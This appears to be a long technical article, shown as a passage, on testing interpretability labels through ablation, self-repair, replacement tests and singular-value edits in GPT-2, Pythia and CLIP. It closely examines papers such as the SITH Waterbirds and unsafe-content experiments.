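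Zeroing also changes the length of the residual stream, which the model rescales before computing its logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head most supported the correct next token. Zero ablation shortened the stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. Rescaling a shorter stream amplifies everything that remains in it. For another head, in the last attention layer, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it.

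Editing the weights doesn't avoid any of these problems. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablate components by zeroing their weights. They warn that ablation "is not removal", because it shifts later activations away from their normal range. Setting a singular value to zero has the same problem.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An ablation can also miss its target altogether. Huang found this on a copying task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For example, after "pencil river stone cloud. pencil river stone", the model should continue with "cloud".

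Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the 12 heads' outputs into 768 numbers, multiplies them by the output matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. Each resulting number can depend on all 12 heads. The code that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication, so it removed a slice of every head's contribution and left most of the target head's contribution in place. The correct version zeroes the target head's 64 numbers before the multiplication, which is equivalent to zeroing that head's block of the output matrix.

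Huang ablated all 144 heads both ways on 100 examples. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under each method did not overlap. Anyone using the faulty ranking would have labelled the wrong heads. Both versions run without errors and change the output, so Huang's code includes tests that check directly which numbers the edit altered.

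### Why accuracy hides effects

Huang ranked the heads by log-probability because accuracy would not have shown most of the ablations' effects. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right, and its accuracy drops only when an ablation changes the top prediction. If an ablation lowers the probability of "cloud" from 0.9 to 0.5, "cloud" is still the top prediction and accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.59.

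The comparison task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, has the opposite problem. GPT-2 small gets 0% of these sums right, so its accuracy can't fall any further. An ablation that cuts the probability of the correct sum from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers its log-probability by 2.3, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the ablation had no off-target effect on arithmetic.

### Five heads and a thousand random draws

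Using the correct ablation and log-probability as the measure, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on the first 100 copying examples and tested them on another 100. The second set is necessary because the top five of 144 heads will look strong partly by luck. Luck had little effect here, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets correlated at 0.974.

On the held-out examples, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the effect of the selected five, and neither did any of 1,000 draws from the same layers.

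It is much less clear whether the heads are specific to copying. Removing them lowered log-probability by 0.139 more on copying than on arithmetic, and random sets of heads would show a gap at least that large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them changes the input to nearly everything that follows. General disruption therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as a role in copying.

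Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with six layers:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 72 |
| Correlation between faulty and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top-five heads in common | 0 | 0 |
| Average drop, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Average drop, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Average drop, other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
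| Extra drop on copying compared with arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for the extra drop | 0.078, then 0.274 | 0.001 |

The selected heads in DistilGPT2 did affect copying more than arithmetic, so the procedure can detect specificity. Copying accuracy in this model was 90%, further from the ceiling. But arithmetic is a weak comparison for both models because neither can do it. A task that the model performs well without copying would better test whether the heads have a special role.

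Huang used only zero ablation, so spoofing may account for part of the 0.412. Huang also zeroed the control heads, which partly accounts for this, but a head with an unusually large output would probably cause more spoofing than others in its layer.

### Self-repair

Even a correctly implemented ablation can show no effect when the component's label is correct, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it by comparing the component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of a token, with the total effect of the ablation, which is how much that logit changes once all the later layers have responded. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The other 0.3 is self-repair.

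McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this throughout a language model with 7 billion parameters. They resample-ablated each attention and MLP layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also break the layers that use its output. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation, so they named the effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top prediction down, also pushed it down less.

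Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logits at the middle layers. The direct effect of the ablated layer best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though its developers hadn't used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts of a network off. One earlier hypothesis had proposed dropout as the reason models learn to compensate.

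Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families. The repair was partial on average but varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Rescaling of the residual stream alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. They think self-repair is tolerable when the goal is to find the important components, because components differ so much in importance that partial repair rarely changes which ones stand out. It is a bigger problem for someone testing a label, who needs to know the size of an effect and would count "no effect" as evidence against the label.

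### Backups and counterweights

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "lake", but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3. Either of two mechanisms could produce this difference. One is a backup, a second component that contributes nothing until the head is ablated and then adds 0.7. The other is a counterweight, a component that subtracts 0.7 whenever the head is active and stops when the head is ablated.

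How to interpret the 0.3 depends on whether the head has a counterweight or a backup. If it has a counterweight, the intact model gained only 0.3 from the two together, so the ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution. If it has a backup, the intact model gained the full 1.0 from the head, and the ablation hides most of that gain. The label "promotes water words" is true of the head in both cases.

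*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of a word if earlier layers are predicting it and it has already appeared in the text. If a researcher ablates an earlier head that was copying the word, the later head has nothing left to suppress, which partly offsets the ablation. This effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair on one narrow task.

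Ahmad and colleagues argue that nearly all self-repair may work this way. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They moved these neurons through a range of doses and measured how 81 later directions responded. Plotted against dose, the response should bend for a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, and form a straight line for a counterweight. They found a reliable linear response in 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two further doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

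This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but weaker evidence against backups, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position and chose the 81 directions because they write words related to truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Counterweights also fit a pattern in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just wrote. The cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs averages about −0.2, and the next layer corrects more when the previous one writes more strongly. Removing part of a layer's output would therefore also remove some of the correction. However, they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers first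 noticed self-repair, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

### Self-repair in small and large models

How much self-repair hides seems to depend on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used six models from the Pythia family, which all had the same training data, and chose the ablations so that each model lost a similar amount of direct contribution. Then they repeated the test while holding the main compensating heads at the outputs they had before the ablation. Four of the six models gave these results, measured as the gap in logits between the right name and the wrong one:

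| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the gap | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly improved performance. A researcher testing the label "retrieves the right name" would have rejected it, although almost all of the predicted effect appeared when the compensating heads could no longer respond. In the largest model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output even though the compensating heads could still respond. If this holds for other tasks, a null result in a small model is weaker evidence against a label than the same result in a large one.

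Partial weight edits can trigger self-repair as well as full ablation can. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model very coarsely, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap fell by only 0.54.

If removing a component has no effect, holding other components fixed is a useful way to check whether they compensated for the removal. But if the researcher holds every later component fixed, only the direct effect remains, and that follows from the component's output and the unembedding matrix. A label that came from projecting that output onto words would then pass the test almost automatically. If the researcher holds fixed only the components suspected of compensating, the removal can still affect the rest of the model, and those effects could show that the label is wrong.

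The effect of removing one component depends on which others are present. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained a gate value between 0 and 1 for every head in several Llama 3 models to find sets of heads that were sufficient for a task, and repeated this from ten random starting points. On grammar tasks, around 70% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but fewer than 2% did in all ten. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% did in all ten, so some tasks leave the model fewer alternative sets of heads to use.

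Shah and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They tried to predict the effect of zeroing a random 5 or 10% of a network's components. Predictions that added up the effects of ablating each component by itself correlated with the true results at 0.34 to 0.65, while estimates from many earlier joint ablations reached 0.65 to 0.76.

Self-repair doesn't always happen, though. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports it in models that make predictions from tables of data, but in one of them, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically didn't recover after an early layer was removed.

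### Putting the explanation in the component's place

Ablating a component can show that it matters, but its label may still be wrong. A stricter test is to replace the component's output with the output the label predicts, then check whether the model still works.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this with attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They recorded where each head attended in a set of simple children's stories and gave a summary of the recordings to a language model, which wrote a short Python program to predict the attention weights from the text alone. For example, a program might predict attention to the first token or to the previous word. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlapped with the head's real ones, dividing the sum of the smaller weight in each pair by the sum of the larger. If a head divides its attention 0.8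 and 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 67%.

The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150. Each program was generated from its own head's data, but for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small, a program generated for a different head fitted better.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with programs in three of the models, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a 16% rise is an extra loss of about 0.15 per token. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of the heads were replaced.

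The comparison with wrong programs is the easier test, because a wrong program makes the head copy information from the wrong tokens (spoofing), which did more damage than zeroing the same heads. The correct programs also beat zeroing at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Many of the best-fitting programs just attend to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that those heads do very little.

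Question-answering benchmarks were even less sensitive, and the models kept their scores with 30 to 40% of heads replaced. In GPT-2, however, deleting the same heads gave almost the same scores as replacing them until the edits covered about half of all heads. Good scores after replacement are evidence for the programs only to the extent that deleting the heads would have lowered the scores more.

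Self-repair can make a good label fail an ablation, but it can also make a poor explanation pass a replacement test by compensating for what the explanation leaves out. The programs also replace only the attention weights, which determine which positions the head reads from. The original value-output matrix still determines what the head copies, so these results don't test a label such as "copies the colour of the object".

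A researcher could use a simple replacement test to check the label "water" on a single direction. Someone who sees only the text marks each passage as being about water or not. The researcher then sets the direction's coefficient to its average for water passages or its average for other passages, according to the mark. Suppose that using one overall average for every passage lowers the model's log-probability per token by 0.20, and using the two averages lowers it by 0.05. The label would then account for three quarters of what the direction's variation contributes.

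## Scaling singular values up or down

Removing a whole head is an imprecise way to test a label that covers only part of what the head does. In the CLIP model that Gentile and colleagues studied, each head has 64 singular directions, and a label such as "beaches" may fit only one of them. A researcher can test that label by changing that direction's singular value and leaving the rest of the matrix unchanged.

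### Changing one term of the sum

Take a head's value-output matrix, written as a sum of singular directions, and multiply the first singular value by $\alpha$:

$$M' = \alpha\,\sigma_1 w_1 r_1^\top + \sum_{k \ge 2} \sigma_k w_k r_k^\top .$$

The output directions $w_k$ are perpendicular to one another, so only the first term contributes to the component of the head's output along $w_1$. The edit multiplies this component by $\alpha$ and leaves the components along the other directions unchanged. The component along $w_1$ disappears when $\alpha = 0$, doubles when $\alpha = 2$, and changes sign when $\alpha$ is negative.

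Transformers don't store $M$ itself, only the value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$ whose product it is. A researcher can make the edit by changing either of them:

$$W_O' = \big(I + (\alpha - 1)\, w_1 w_1^\top\big)\, W_O \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_V' = W_V \big(I + (\alpha - 1)\, r_1 r_1^\top\big).$$

Changing $W_O$ and changing $W_V$ give the same $M'$. The two edits differ only if the value weights have a bias, which makes the head also add a constant vector to the stream. Changing $W_O$ rescales the part of this constant that lies along $w_1$, while changing $W_V$ leaves the constant unchanged.

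### What happens to concepts that overlap the direction

Suppose a tiny network has the weight matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$. Its singular directions are $(1, 0)$, with singular value 3, and $(0, 1)$, with singular value 1. A researcher has labelled $(1, 0)$ "water". Photographs of open water produce the input $(1, 0)$, and photographs of boats produce $(0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length 1 but points only partly along the water direction.

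For boats, the original output is $(1.8, 0.8)$, with length $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.97$. Zeroing the first singular value leaves $(0, 0.8)$, with length 0.8, so the output is about 59% shorter. Other values of $\alpha$ have these effects:

| $\alpha$ | Output for water | Output for boats | Change in length for boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | −59% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | (0.9, 0.8) | −39% |
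| 1 | (3, 0) | (1.8, 0.8) | none |
| 2 | (6, 0) | (3.6, 0.8) | +87% |

So an edit aimed at water removes more than half of what this matrix writes about boats, although the label doesn't include boats. The loss depends on the singular values as well as the overlap, because the squared length of the output is $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 (r_k^\top x)^2$ and the edit removes one term of this sum. Zeroing the same direction would shorten the boat output by only 20% if both singular values were 1, and by 3% if they were 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1. Zeroing a direction therefore weakens overlapping concepts most when that direction is one of the strongest in its head.

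A researcher can calculate these losses before making the edit by running the model on photographs of boats, harbours and beaches and measuring how much of each input lies along $r_1$. If the edited model performs worse on boats by about the calculated amount, the result is consistent with the label. A similar loss on photographs of bicycles would be harder to explain if the label is correct.

Overlaps like this are probably typical. The dictionary that Gentile and colleagues used to label CLIP contains about 1.35 million concepts, but a head can have at most 64 perpendicular directions, so most concepts can't have a direction of their own.

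Scaling a singular value also affects inputs that point the opposite way along its direction. Suppose photographs of deserts produce the input $(-1, 0)$. The matrix turns this into $(-3, 0)$, and zeroing the first singular value removes that output too. A label that names only "water" leaves out the edit's effect on desert photographs.

### Nearly equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine the directions. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$ doubles every input. One valid pair of singular directions is $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but the diagonals $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ are just as valid, and so is any other perpendicular pair. In general, if $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$ and $R$ is any rotation, then

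$$\sigma \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_1 & r_2 \end{pmatrix}^\top = \sigma \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 \end{pmatrix} R\, R^\top \begin{pmatrix} r_1 & r_2 \end{pmatrix}^\top ,$$

so rotating both pairs of vectors in the same way gives the same matrix.

The labels depend on which pair of directions the decomposition software returns. If $(1, 0)$ stands for lakes and $(0, 1)$ for the colour blue, the first pair would get the labels "lakes" and "blue", while the diagonals might get "blue lakes" and "lakes that aren't blue". Each set of labels is accurate for its own directions, but zeroing "lakes" and zeroing "blue lakes" are different edits with different results.

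Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of $\mathrm{diag}(2.01, 1.99)$ turns the singular directions by about 39°, close to the 45° diagonals. The same change to $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ turns them by only 1.4°. The rotation depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values.

A researcher can therefore check a label by adding a little noise to the weights, recomputing the decomposition and seeing whether the labelling method still produces the same words. If two directions keep mixing, the researcher can scale both by the same factor. The plane they span is stable even when the directions within it aren't, so an edit to the whole plane is well defined.

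Fine-tuning is a natural version of this check because it changes the weights slightly. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on flowers, pets and birds, and the output directions in each head barely moved. This suggests that the strongest directions are fairly stable. But their similarity score weights each pair of directions by its singular values, so weak directions could have mixed without lowering the score much.

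### Whether concepts line up with singular directions

Even a perfectly stable direction may not correspond to anything the network uses. The decomposition finds the perpendicular directions that a matrix stretches most, and there is no obvious reason these should represent concepts.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a partial explanation. They trained a small artificial network in which they could observe the features directly. The network stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head had to attend from the current token to another token when the current token contained one chosen feature and the other token contained a second. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. In a larger version with 100 features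 and 20 such pairs, the features in every pair aligned with singular vectors.

They also proved that, with one pair, the singular vector is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} x_1$, where $x_1$ is the chosen feature and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all the features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vector points along $x_1$. If they overlap, it tilts away from the competing features. With water at $(1, 0)$ and boats at $(0.6, 0.8)$, it would be $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is 37° from water and perpendicular to boats. Zeroing that direction would not affect the boats feature, unlike the edit in the earlier example.

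The result gives some reason to expect singular directions to be meaningful, but it concerns the matrix that determines *where* a head attends, while Gentile and colleagues edit the value-output matrix. The 20 pairs in the larger network also had 20 different target strengths, so near-ties were unlikely.

Other ways of splitting a matrix may suit the network better. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) captured more of a language model's layer outputs by decomposing blocks of columns separately. Other researchers train rank-one components that don't have to be perpendicular.

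### Labels and knockouts in GPT-2

Researchers have used singular directions to label language models since 2022, when two of them projected the directions of GPT-2 medium onto its vocabulary. In one attention head, different directions promoted words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The same procedure produced no coherent groups of words from random matrices, so the themes came from training.

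They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the input weights of each of the 24 MLP layers, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top words shared a theme. Interpretable directions were more common in later layers, and the strongest direction in a matrix often just separated common words from rare ones. They also tried GPT-3 as a labeller, but it tended to produce themes for word lists that had none, so they added a second prompt to check its answers.

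They then removed single directions by setting their singular values to zero. In one head near the end of the model, on a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered that word's log-probability much more than removing the head's other directions did. Removing the "ice" direction raised it. Comparing directions within the same head controls for location, but not for the size of the singular value.

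This is a fairly easy test for the label to pass. The researchers called the direction "fire" because its output vector has a large dot product with the unembedding vector for "fire". The direction is so close to the end of the model that few later layers can alter its effect, so removing it will change the logit of "fire" whenever the prompt activates it. The knockout shows that the prompt activated the direction with the expected sign, which the projection could not show. It shows much less about whether the direction represents fire more broadly, for example in a passage about arson that never uses the word.

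The knockouts rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The researchers thought this was because many layers did similar work in parallel, so the model still produced the word after they removed one direction. As with self-repair, a label can therefore be correct even if removing its direction has little effect. The researchers suggested editing several directions together, which solves the problem of small effects but makes it harder to test any one label.

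Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, developed the approach for MLP layers. They treat each term of the decomposition as a "detector" for an input pattern paired with an "effector" that writes an output, and they measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. On GPT-2 models, this was orders of magnitude faster than training a separate tool such as a sparse autoencoder. Their measure can identify which directions to test, but a large contribution is compatible with many labels.

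### Masks and a misleading "feminine" direction

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let an optimiser choose which singular values to reduce. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value, and trained the masks to minimise

$$D(P\,\|\,P_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k ,$$

where $P$ is the original model's prediction and $P_m$ the masked model's. The KL divergence keeps the predictions close, and the sum pushes as many masks as possible towards zero. For most matrices, they filled in the masked part with activations from a slightly different prompt, so the edit resembles a gradual counterfactual ablation more than a deletion.

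They used three tasks: naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, completing a year so that it is later than one already given, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Same prediction as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.79 | 77% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
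| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.77 | 86% |

A small share of the directions reproduces most of the behaviour on names and pronouns. The masked model matched the full model's prediction on years only a third of the time, but this figure may overstate the damage because many different years can be correct.

The masks also revealed a direction whose natural label would be misleading. The strongest direction in one head of the last layer writes words such as "herself", "her" and "she", so a label based on its output words would be "feminine". Its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of the other pronoun directions Ahmad, Joshi and Modi list. Yet its mask fell to about 0.00001, because the direction is almost equally active for prompts that call for "he" and prompts that call for "she", with average coefficients $r_k^\top x$ of 0.755 and 0.774 respectively.

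Multiplying the direction's coefficient by its singular value gives about 16.7 units towards feminine words for male names and 17.1 for female names, a difference of 0.4. Another direction, in the layer before, has a smaller singular value of 9.15, but its coefficient goes from −0.273 for male names to 0.652 for female names, a difference of about 8.5 units after multiplying. Both directions fit the label "promotes feminine words", but only the second fits "carries the person's gender".

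Setting this singular value to zero could be harmful, even though its mask is near zero. Masking the direction changes almost nothing because its coefficient is almost the same on the replacement prompt as on the original. Zeroing the singular value would remove a push of about 17 units from every prompt, male or female. Nearly all of this direction's effect is in the average, rather than the remainder, as the opening section defines them.

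To test the other pronoun directions, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi replaced their coefficients with the averages from prompts of the opposite gender, multiplied the singular values by a factor, and counted how often the prediction switched:

| Factor on the singular values | "He" changed to "she", male prompts | "She" changed to "he", female prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
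| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The row with a factor of 1 is the best test of the label because it uses values that occur in normal text. On male prompts, the results fit the label well. On female prompts, the swap reduced the average logit advantage of "she" from 2.84 to 1.01, but "she" usually stayed ahead. Something else still favoured "she", and the always-active feminine direction may be part of the reason, since swapping between two nearly equal averages can't remove its effect.

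At a factor of 20, the logit difference on male prompts went from 2.5 in favour of "he" to 42 in favour of "she". This shows that the researchers can control the output, but a difference of 42 is far outside the model's normal range and adds little to the evidence for the label. They added the change at the end of the residual stream, where no later layer could respond to it, so the switching rates measure only its direct effect on the output.

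### Labelling 4,096 directions in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues made the most extensive edits to labelled singular values so far, using a method they call SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). They decomposed four layers with 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions.

To label a direction, they project its output vector into the space that CLIP uses for both images and captions, then describe it with concepts from the dictionary:

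1. Choose the concept whose vector is most similar to the direction.
2. Subtract the part of the direction that the chosen concepts explain.
3. Choose another concept that matches what is left and also resembles the concepts already chosen.
4. Refit the concepts' weights, none of which may be negative, and repeat until there are five.

The algorithm described one direction as "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". The preference for similar concepts makes such sets easier to read, but if a direction carries two unrelated things, the algorithm will tend to use all five concepts to describe one of them. Without that preference, the sets fitted the directions better but were less coherent.

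The weights cannot be negative, so each set describes only one end of the direction. Which end it describes is arbitrary because the sign of $w_k$ is arbitrary.

As a check, Gentile and colleagues found the photographs whose internal vectors were most similar to each output direction, and a vision-language model judged that they matched the labels well. This evidence is correlational and concerns what a direction writes, which can be quite different from the inputs that trigger it. In a head concerned with colours, one direction reads "orange" and writes "purple", and another reads "yellow" and writes "blue". In a head for places, the strongest direction reads the rooms of a house and writes outdoor locations. In a head for people, the strongest direction reads women and writes men.

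Gentile and colleagues take these pairs as a sign that the two sides of a direction share a theme, and they clearly do. But the pairs also make the result of an edit harder to predict. Zeroing "outdoor locations" removes a response to photographs of rooms or, when the coefficient is negative, to whatever lies at the opposite end. "Indoors or outdoors" might be a better label for the whole direction than either place alone.

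### Removing backgrounds

For the Waterbirds edit, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, scored each of the 4,096 sets of concepts from 1 to 5 for how strongly it related to backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to zero wherever the score was 3 or more. They used no bird photographs to choose the directions, so they couldn't have tuned their choice by checking which removals raised accuracy.

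They compared the result with two other edits. One zeroed the same number of randomly chosen singular values, with results averaged over five runs. The other removed whole heads selected using TextSpan, an earlier method by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt that labels a head from its activations on a large set of images.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
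| Random singular values zeroed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads labelled by TextSpan removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions labelled by SITH zeroed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate, so a misleading background should do the most harm there. Accuracy rose by 22.7 points in this group, compared with 9.2 points overall. This pattern is expected if the edit removed information about scenery, and the random edits didn't produce it. It is good evidence that the labels, taken together, contain information about what the directions do.

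This result is weaker evidence that labels for single directions are better than labels for heads. Removing whole heads produced about 90% of the improvement, both overall and in the worst group. Gentile and colleagues had to rerun TextSpan's edit with zero ablation to make the comparison fair, since their method uses no data. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means instead might have done less unintended damage and narrowed the gap.

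The random edits match the labelled ones only in number, not in layer, head or singular value size. If the background directions are stronger than average, zeroing them would change the model more than a random edit would, whatever their labels. A better control would pair each zeroed direction with another from the same head that writes about as much on typical photographs, as measured by $\sigma_k |r_k^\top x|$.

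The size of the edit alone probably doesn't explain the result, since a larger random disturbance would be more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it by 9 points. A more serious alternative is that removing almost any direction unrelated to birds would help. CLIP only has to distinguish land birds from water birds in these photographs, so directions for furniture or clothing can only add noise. Zeroing an equally strong set of directions with labels such as "materials" or "clothing" would test this. If accuracy rose as much, the result would support the label "background" no more than the label "not a bird".

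If the label is correct and the zeroed directions carry information about scenery, the edited model should also get worse at recognising scenery. For example, it should more often confuse a lake with a forest in photographs without birds. This would test the label more directly than better bird classification does, but Gentile and colleagues don't report a scene-recognition test.

They also don't report how the background edit affected unrelated tasks, such as reading text or naming household objects. The on-target effect is clear, but without those results the size of the off-target effects is unknown. An edit that removed colour and half of the model's knowledge of vehicles along with scenery could still produce the same Waterbirds figures.

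### One result for many labels

Even with perfect controls, the Waterbirds result would test the labels only as a group. Gentile and colleagues don't say how many directions they zeroed, so suppose it was 200. The random edits lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, or 0.0075 points per direction. If all 200 labels were right, removing each direction would have raised accuracy by 0.046 points on average. If only 100 were right and the other 100 directions behaved like random ones, removing each correctly labeled direction would have raised it by about 0.1 points on average. Both cases produce the same total gain of 9.2 points, so the total doesn't determine how many labels are right.

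The combined effect may not equal the sum of the individual ones, since the effects of single ablations added up only roughly in Shah and colleagues' image classifiers. Removing some of the background directions may have no effect until the others are gone.

A researcher could test individual labels by restoring the directions one at a time. After zeroing the whole group, the researcher would restore the original singular value of the direction labelled "ocean beach" and check whether the image vectors for beaches move towards the caption "a photo of a beach". The vectors for forests should stay about where they were. Such small changes would show up in the similarities between images and captions, but not in accuracy. The experiment would need one run over the test images per direction, which is practical for a model of this size.

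Dividing the group by score would take less work. If GPT-5-mini's scores track what the directions do, zeroing directions scored 5 should help more per direction than zeroing directions scored 3.

### Unsafe content

The same method did much less when Gentile and colleagues tried to suppress unsafe content, such as violence and nudity. They tested it on ViSU, a dataset that pairs safe and unsafe versions of images and captions. Given an unsafe query, the model should return the safe counterpart. The table shows how often the right safe item was among the top ten results:

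| Query | Original CLIP | After the edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Safe-CLIP is a model that other researchers trained specifically for this purpose. Its scores show that much larger improvements are possible, although the comparison is only approximate because it started from a different version of CLIP. The singular-value edit gained 0.2 points on unsafe captions and 1.5 on unsafe images, and it kept performance on safe queries almost unchanged. The paper presents this as an improvement, but as a test of the labels it is close to a null result. The table has no random edit for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 1.5 points is more than chance.

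Several explanations are consistent with the labels being correct. The edit affects only attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder, but earlier layers and the MLP layers also write to the image vector. The edit also leaves the text encoder, which processes unsafe captions, unchanged. That may be why image queries improved more than caption queries.

The way they set the singular values could also have weakened the effect. They set a direction's singular value to 0 if GPT-5-mini scored it 4 or 5 for unsafe content, and to −1 if the score was 3, to push images away from the unsafe concept. So the directions with a weaker connection to unsafe content got the stronger treatment. The strength of the −1 edit also depended on the original value, because changing a singular value from 4 to −1 multiplies it by −0.25, while changing it from 0.5 to −1 multiplies it by −2.

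Reversing a direction works as intended only if the coefficient is positive. Suppose $w_k$ points towards "violence" and a harmless photograph has a coefficient of −2. With a singular value of 1, the head writes $-2w_k$, which points away from violence, but after the edit it writes $+2w_k$, which points towards it. Zeroing doesn't have this problem, so an edit that only zeroed singular values would be easier to interpret.

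A correct label doesn't guarantee that an edit will be useful. If zeroing a "violence" direction removed exactly the information about violence that the direction adds, the label would be correct, even if retrieval barely changed because other parts of the model added the same information. Comparing the image vectors before and after the edit would distinguish this case from a wrong label, because it would show whether the edit moved violent photographs away from violent captions at all.

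### Amplifying directions for a task

In the third set of edits, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions as well as weakening them. For a dataset of flowers, for instance, they broke the class names down into related concepts and calculated how closely each direction's label matched these. They then multiplied each singular value by

$$\alpha_k = \max(0.8,\; R_k + \tau),$$

where $R_k$ is the match between the label and the task, and $\tau$ is a constant that they chose so that only the best matches would get a factor above 1. No direction lost more than a fifth of its strength.

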